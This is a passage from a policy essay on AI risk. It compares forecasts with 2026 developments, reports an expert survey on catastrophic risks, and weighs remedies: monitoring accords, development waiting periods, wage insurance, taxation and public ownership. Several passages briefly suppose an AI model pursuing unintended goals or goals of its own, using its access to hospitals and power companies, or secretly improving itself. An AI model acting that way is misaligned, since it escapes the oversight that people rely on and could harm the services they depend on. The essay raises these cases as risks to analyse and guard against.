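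Both sides also agree that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably act as people intend, so it should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want independent auditors to test leading models and the law to protect employees who report dangers. Both think it would be dangerous for AI to improve itself rapidly in secret.

### The evidence of 2026

The joint statement included a forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, that forecast was wrong by more than two years. In November 2026 a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). That month Sanjeev Khanna and two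 co-authors also solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model and said their own part was checking, simplifying and explaining, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

Outside limits matter least in mathematics, where a proof needs no patients or factories and a computer can often check it. AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine in this respect, and AI is advancing quickly there too. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended research tasks while a separate coding agent ran them. Opus used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by any of 24 human experts. If that advantage held for all AI research, a year's experiments would need about five months' worth of computing.

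The supply of chips is one important outside limit on AI research. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for this research. The *AI 2027* group estimated that overall progress was about 65 per cent as fast as their scenario had predicted, according to a comment in the newsletter Second Thoughts. But they estimated that AI was speeding up its own development by only 17 per cent as much as predicted. That estimate may be out of date, since the efficiency measured in *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

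Most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI's abilities would leap ahead with little economic effect at first. But *AI 2027* also predicts that the economy will look fairly normal until AI takes over AI research, so light use by firms isn't evidence against that forecast. The most informative sign would be whether AI companies' research keeps accelerating as people do less of it.

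### Can AI outperform trained forecasters?

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction that is easier to test: AI would "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple software. They argued that world events involve a lot of chance and that trained teams already score close to the best possible. Alexander saw no reason to think teams were that close, since the best human forecasters have kept improving on earlier ones.

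In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (Agence France-Presse, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Winning an open contest doesn't show that AI can beat a trained team, which Metaculus tests separately. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

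Taken literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still holds, because the AI systems tied with human forecasters but did not beat them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. For forecasting, "already false" is too strong, but the AI systems closed nearly the whole gap with humans in a year.

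A tie could mean that both teams are close to the limit of what anyone can know. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance of 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.21 on average, while one who says 60 per cent scores 0.22. Near the limit, then, even a perfect forecaster has only a tiny advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor were probably right about the limit if the tie lasts for several years while models keep improving, and wrong if AI pulls clearly ahead.

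A tie between AI and professional forecasters matters in practice whichever explanation is right, because AI can cheaply answer thousands of questions, more than ten professionals could. A small charity or a poor country's finance ministry could soon have forecasts about as good as those of a large bank.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to judge 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts judged each risk twice, first assuming that nobody took new measures against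 it, then assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

| Average estimated chance of catastrophe | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

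AI pursuing unintended goals is the risk closest to superintelligence. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deliberate misuse as well as loss of control, so its top ranking does not show that experts fear superintelligence most. Even with practical measures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Three of them come largely from the spread of AI: concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The experts explained that the companies building AI are well placed to capture its benefits, which technical safeguards can't change.

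These figures do not show that structural risks are more serious than superintelligence. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For concentration of power without new measures, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 12 to 25 per cent. The definition of catastrophe also covers events of very different severity. One per cent of American national income is more than $200 billion a year, so a fairly ordinary economic setback could count as a catastrophe alongside human extinction.

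The experts may also be more worried than most, because they rated only risks in their own fields and people who volunteer for such surveys may be especially concerned. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with proven records do. The survey also ended in November 2025, before most of the advances described above.

### How each kind of risk makes the other worse

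A company that delays a model for more safety tests bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Competition therefore weakens the precautions that might prevent a loss of control. Saeri and colleagues add that competition tempts companies to press governments for weaker rules. Developers and governments, the two groups the experts held most responsible for preventing harm, could then become less careful at the same time. Debt probably adds to the pressure, since a company that owes large payments on data centres is less able to postpone a profitable release.

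Societies weakened by the spread of AI would also be less able to respond to a dangerous system. A government coping with mass unemployment or a banking crisis has less time to supervise AI laboratories, and its agencies may have lost the staff who could judge what the companies tell them. Reliance on a few suppliers would add to the danger. If most hospitals and power companies used one developer's model, and that model began to pursue goals of its own, it would already have access to their systems.

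Rapid progress towards superintelligence would make the structural harms worse, because people would have less time to adjust. Taking a three-year course to enter an occupation is a reasonable risk if AI needs fifteen years to learn that occupation, but a very poor one if it needs two. Courts and schools would have to rewrite rules they had just introduced.

Even a false belief that superintelligence is near could do harm. Jedlička compares such expectations to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. Investors who expect superintelligence soon may finance too many data centres, and governments that fear a rival will build it first may drop safety rules.

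Experience with ordinary AI can also help. In the joint statement, both sides say that widespread use of AI teaches people about its strengths and dangers. An agency that has dealt with several minor failures will probably be better prepared for a serious one than an agency that has never used the technology.

### Where the remedies conflict

Having fewer companies able to build the most advanced AI could reduce the risk from superintelligence but increase economic and institutional risks. If each company had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did so would be about 9.6 per cent a year with ten companies and about 2 per cent with two. But if only two companies supplied the whole economy, they could charge more, an outage at either could stop half the country's AI services, and both would have great influence over the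 government that licensed them.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but argues that it is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They concede that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because a criminal can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to change. But they think restricting access to AI would fail. Makers of nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and downloadable models are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would have to license models,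 restrict free ones and perhaps control what researchers publish.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society harder to damage. Hospitals, schools and power companies could use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, and firms that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests more carefully. They recall that the American government restricted encryption software in the 1990s, fearing that criminals would use it, and later relaxed the rules. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

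Such defences help against criminals and accidents but may do little against a superintelligence. Alexander compares this to computer security, where a good password stops an ordinary hacker but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Alexander argues that it is safer, against an opponent that capable, to make sure the AI never wants to harm people. How much freedom and competition is worth giving up therefore depends heavily on how likely one thinks superintelligence is.

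Kasirzadeh proposes combining central oversight of the most advanced developers with separate bodies that watch for accumulating harm in each sector. That would cover both kinds of risk, but the central body would still have to decide who may build the most powerful AI. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) think countries need enough stability between rival powers before they can build a society in which people keep real control over AI. On that view, a country that concentrates AI in a few companies to reduce the danger at home may make things worse if its rivals see the move as an attempt to dominate them.

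## What can be done when no single actor is at fault?

The law usually deals with a dangerous product by making whoever was careless pay for the harm. That works badly when harm comes from many careful decisions. A graduate who never gets a first job because firms have given beginners' work to AI has nobody to sue. No employer owed her a job, the model worked as advertised, and she can't show which firm would otherwise have hired her. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, but that liability alone is not enough. A fault-based rule suits a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but it makes nobody liable for a general fall in wages.

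Testing a model before release has a different weakness. An evaluator can test in a laboratory whether a model will help somebody make a pathogen, but not how it will affect translators' pay. That depends on the model's price, on rival models and on how much more translation customers order, which evaluators cannot observe before release. An American executive order of June 2026 asked developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Even 90 days would be too short to observe how a labour market responds.

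Economists often recommend taxing a harmful activity in proportion to the damage it does, which works even when no one is at fault. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that such a tax is inadequate for AI, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them expects.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its leading models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses both, and an independent board committee receives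 the reports. The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems without anyone intending it.

The companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

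These checks target misuse and accidents. Of the structural risks, they are most relevant to dependence on a few suppliers, since a developer with better controls should have fewer faults that affect all its customers at once. But the auditors examine the developer, not the hospitals that might have to manage without it. The accord does nothing about wages, data-centre debt, overloaded courts or the political influence of people without work, and it does not bind foreign governments.

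### Slowing adoption where harm is hard to undo

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can adopt a productive technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. People learn about the danger over time, so the best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later if the danger appears to be low.

Suppose AI would save each of a country's 100 benefits offices $1 million a year. There is a 10 per cent chance that it would also do lasting damage, such as the loss of skilled caseworkers, which would cost $40 million per office and become visible after three years. Over ten years, installing it everywhere at once would save $1,000 million and cause expected damage of $400 million, a net gain of $600 million. Trying it in five offices first, and extending it to the other 95 after three years only if no damage appeared, would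 bring an expected net gain of about $629 million. If the chance of damage were only 5 per cent, however, installing it everywhere at once would bring the larger gain, $800 million compared with $672 million, so the right speed depends on a probability that nobody knows.

Without regulation, firms in this model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. According to the abstract of the published *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. The abstract also states that one rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz describes the resulting policy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular uses.

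Guerreiro and his co-authors propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then release or withdraw the system based on the trial's results. But a small trial may not reveal structural harms. A trial in five benefits offices can show whether caseworkers lose their skills. If five law firms stopped hiring juniors during a trial, however, this would not produce a shortage of experienced lawyers, because the firms could still recruit from everyone else.

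Another argument for delay does not depend on uncertainty about danger. An employer who automates a bookkeeper's job counts her salary as a saving but ignores what happens to her next. She may take years to find comparable work, and no bank will lend against wages she has yet to earn. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, calculate that a government should slow automation considerably for this reason, even if it has no wish to redistribute income, and that doing so would raise welfare by 4 per cent. Much of the benefit remains even when social insurance is generous. In their model, the tax used to slow automation can end after about forty years, once displaced workers have found new jobs or retired. No country's experience has yet confirmed the model's 4 per cent figure.

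The strongest argument against delay is that it also means lost income and more deaths. If AI could make the American economy 1 per cent larger, a year's delay would cost about $300 billion, or some $2,200 per household. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND calculated in 2017 that introducing self-driving cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, rather than nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. Delaying medical uses of AI could also lead to avoidable deaths. The case for delay is therefore stronger for uses that save modest sums and are hard to reverse, such as handing benefits decisions to AI, than for uses that save lives and that a regulator can stop.

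### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, late November 2026) outlines an American law that would slow AI development itself. The law would have five parts: risk assessments by the companies, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside each company, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and power to hold back models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. The limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model could be used to help build its successors. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

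Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in the models. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project and wants a much longer slowdown. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay this automation by about four weeks if the company kept it up. Both estimates are very uncertain.

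A delay of a few months would help displaced workers a little. Employers and colleges could move another 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of the workforce into new occupations, at the earlier example's rate of 1.5 per cent a year. The proposal would do more about competition between developers, because all American companies would have to wait at the same time. It would not cover Chinese companies, so Lifland thinks a slowdown long enough to matter needs an international agreement.

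The other structural risks would largely remain. Students and jobseekers could go on using existing models, and customers would depend on the same suppliers, or perhaps on fewer if small developers couldn't afford the evaluators. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei counts "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI. Yet a rise in unemployment would not start the waiting period, which would be triggered by a jump in a model's ability.

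### Cushioning workers

Governments can also let the change happen and compensate the people it hurts. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes wage insurance, training grants and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, with longer-term income support if demand for labour falls permanently.

The best American evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for retraining and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. In an official 2012 evaluation, workers in the programme earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year than similar unemployed people outside it, and the programme's net cost to society was about $54,000 per participant.

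The economist Benjamin Hyman later used a better comparison and found that retraining helped more. Officials decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified, and some officials were stricter than others, so which of two similar workers qualified depended partly on luck. Those who qualified gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total than those who did not. By the end of the ten years, they were no longer earning more per year. Retraining can therefore raise earnings, but the gain fades, and it would presumably fade sooner if AI kept changing the occupations people had trained for.

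Wage insurance pays part of the difference when somebody takes a worse-paid job. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 or over could receive half the gap for two years, up to a total of $10,000. A machinist who went from $48,000 a year to $36,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total, and the extra tax revenue and savings on benefits probably covered the cost of the scheme. If a million people a year claimed the full $10,000, the scheme would cost $10 billion a year, about 0.03 per cent of American GDP.

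Paying employers to keep staff is much less efficient. Suppose a firm with 100 workers plans to dismiss five, and the government offers $5,000 for every worker it keeps. Even if the subsidy saves all five jobs, it costs $500,000, or $100,000 for each job saved.

The strongest objection to all these schemes is that they help people who lose jobs, while AI has so far mostly reduced the hiring of people who never had one. Wage insurance cannot help a graduate with no previous wage. Trade Adjustment Assistance also required officials to find that foreign trade had contributed to a layoff. A similar test for AI would be very hard to apply, since managers can choose whether to blame AI or weak sales. It would be simpler to cover all displaced workers, whatever the cause, and to subsidise training posts for beginners separately. In 2022, Congress instead let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse for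 newly displaced workers.

### Changing who is taxed and who owns

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood examine what governments could tax if wages shrank. In their first stage, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so Korinek and Lockwood would have governments rely more on taxing consumption. Suppose output is 100, wages are 60 and households spend 70. A 30 per cent tax on wages raises 18, but only 13.5 if wages fall to 45. A 25 per cent tax on spending raises 17.5, and still does if the owners of capital spend what workers no longer earn. If those owners save more and household spending falls to 60, the spending tax raises 15.

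In the second stage, AI systems also use most of what they produce, for instance on more chips and power stations. Household spending is then too small a tax base, so Korinek and Lockwood consider taxing the AI systems themselves. They treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Suppose an AI sector of size 100 grows by 10 per cent a year untaxed, or by 5 per cent if the government takes a twentieth of it each year. Taxing now yields 5 a year at first, rising to about 8 after ten years. If the government waits ten years, it collects nothing until then, but 13 a year at first once the tax begins. The best tax depends on how much people prefer income now to income later, and people who had already lost their wages could hardly wait ten years.

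American tax law encourages firms to replace people because it taxes wages more heavily than equipment and software. According to *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, modest reforms could raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 per cent. The study supports adding a tax on automation alongside these reforms, since the last tasks that firms automate save little but still displace workers. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, find that if workers could vote on policy, they would eventually tax capital more heavily than labour and use the money for a partial basic income.

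Capital can move abroad, though, and a tax on chips discourages the investment that would produce the income. Countries with no large AI company can tax what their residents spend on AI, but they have little right to tax the supplier's profits. In January 2026 more than 140 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of a 15 per cent global minimum tax.

Public ownership avoids some of these problems. If a public fund owned a tenth of AI companies worth $10 trillion and paid out 4 per cent of its value a year, each American would receive about $118. If those companies became ten times as valuable because AI had taken over most work, the payment would rise to nearly $1,200, so it would grow as wages fell. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment,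 although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

A public fund that bought AI shares in 2026 might be paying boom prices, and taxpayers would also lose money in a crash. A government that owned much of the industry would also profit from regulating it lightly. Paying citizens a dividend does not by itself restore their political influence. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend by about half when oil revenue fell, even though its recipients could vote.

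### Making it easier to leave a supplier

A right to switch lowers what a supplier can charge without losing customers. One precedent is American toll-free numbers, which business customers could take to a new phone company from 1993. Brian Viard found that as the date approached, AT&T cut its margins on contracts with toll-free numbers relative to contracts without them.

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a similar right. They can leave with two months' notice, and from January 2027 their provider can't charge them for switching. The law can't remove the larger cost of adapting to a new model. If the insurer in the earlier example saved $30,000 in fees, it would still need three years to break even, down from almost four.

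Competition law can stop a leading company from closing off the market. In September 2025, in a case about internet search, an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini assistant. The case had begun almost five years earlier, which is a long time in this industry.

Stress tests can reveal shared weaknesses that no single firm could discover alone. Suppose a regulator asks 50 banks how they would work for three days without their main AI supplier, and 30 name the same backup. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but if the backup has spare capacity for only six banks, 24 of those 30 plans would fail. When American regulators first stress-tested the finances of 19 large banks in 2009, they found that ten needed a total of about $75 billion in extra capital.

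The cost is mostly staff time and spare capacity that sits idle in normal years. The main objection is that a regulator can test only for failures it thinks of. The financial tests worked because regulators could force banks to raise money, but many hospitals and schools that rely on AI have no supervisor with similar powers.

### Strengthening institutions

More staff would let courts and agencies read what they receive. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found that American patent examiners approve more applications, including weaker ones, after a promotion reduces the hours they get for each application. AI tools can save much of the reading time, but they may weaken the staff's skills.

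An agency could protect those skills by having caseworkers decide some claims without AI. If AI cuts the work on a claim by 60 per cent, using it on every claim reduces the total work from 100 units to 40. Having caseworkers decide a randomly chosen tenth of claims without it raises the total to 46. The extra 15 per cent of staff time keeps caseworkers in practice and gives managers a sample for checking the AI.

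Institutions can also make submissions costly again for those who send junk. They could, for example, charge a $100 deposit and refund it if the reader judges the application serious. An applicant who gets the deposit back nine times in ten would pay an average of $10 per application, while one who gets it back one time in five would pay $80. But many people can't spare $100, and a court can't turn away a valid claim because the claimant is poor. Limiting the number of submissions is fairer in that respect. America's National Institutes of Health now accepts at most six grant applications per lead researcher each year, after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round.

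Better measurement would show sooner which of these remedies people need. In March 2025 New York State added a question to its layoff notices asking whether automation or AI was a reason. No employer said yes in the first few months. That may be accurate, but employers have little reason to volunteer the information. Statistics on hiring by age and occupation would be harder to evade and would also reflect jobs that disappear because firms never advertise them.

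### What governments have adopted so far

Few of the measures governments adopted in 2025 and 2026 were designed to address structural risks from AI, and some work against the remedies above.

| Kind of remedy | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Slower adoption | Illinois ban on therapy by AI | Law since August 2025 |
| Slower adoption | Delay of EU rules on high-risk AI uses, such as hiring | Proposed by the European Commission in November 2025; would loosen controls |
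| Taxation | Immediate tax deduction for the full cost of equipment, including chips | US law since July 2025; favours automation |
| Ownership | $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028 | US law since July 2025 |
| Ownership | US government stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel | Agreed in August 2025 |
| Less dependence | EU supervision of 19 technology suppliers critical to finance | Suppliers named in November 2025 |
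| Less dependence | AI stress tests for British finance | Recommended by a parliamentary committee in January 2026 |
| Measurement | Duty to report layoffs caused by AI | US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, introduced in November 2025 |

The children's accounts come closest to spreading ownership of AI, because the money goes into funds of American shares. At a return of 5 per cent above inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by a child's eighteenth birthday, too little to replace a wage. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws requiring leading developers to be more open about safety, but these concern dangerous models, not the labour market.

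Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). The Congress elected in November is keener on regulation, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light rules. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes that constraint. The president's veto power leaves the states, foreign governments and individual agencies freer to act than Congress, but none of them can set American federal taxes or pay for wage insurance nationwide.
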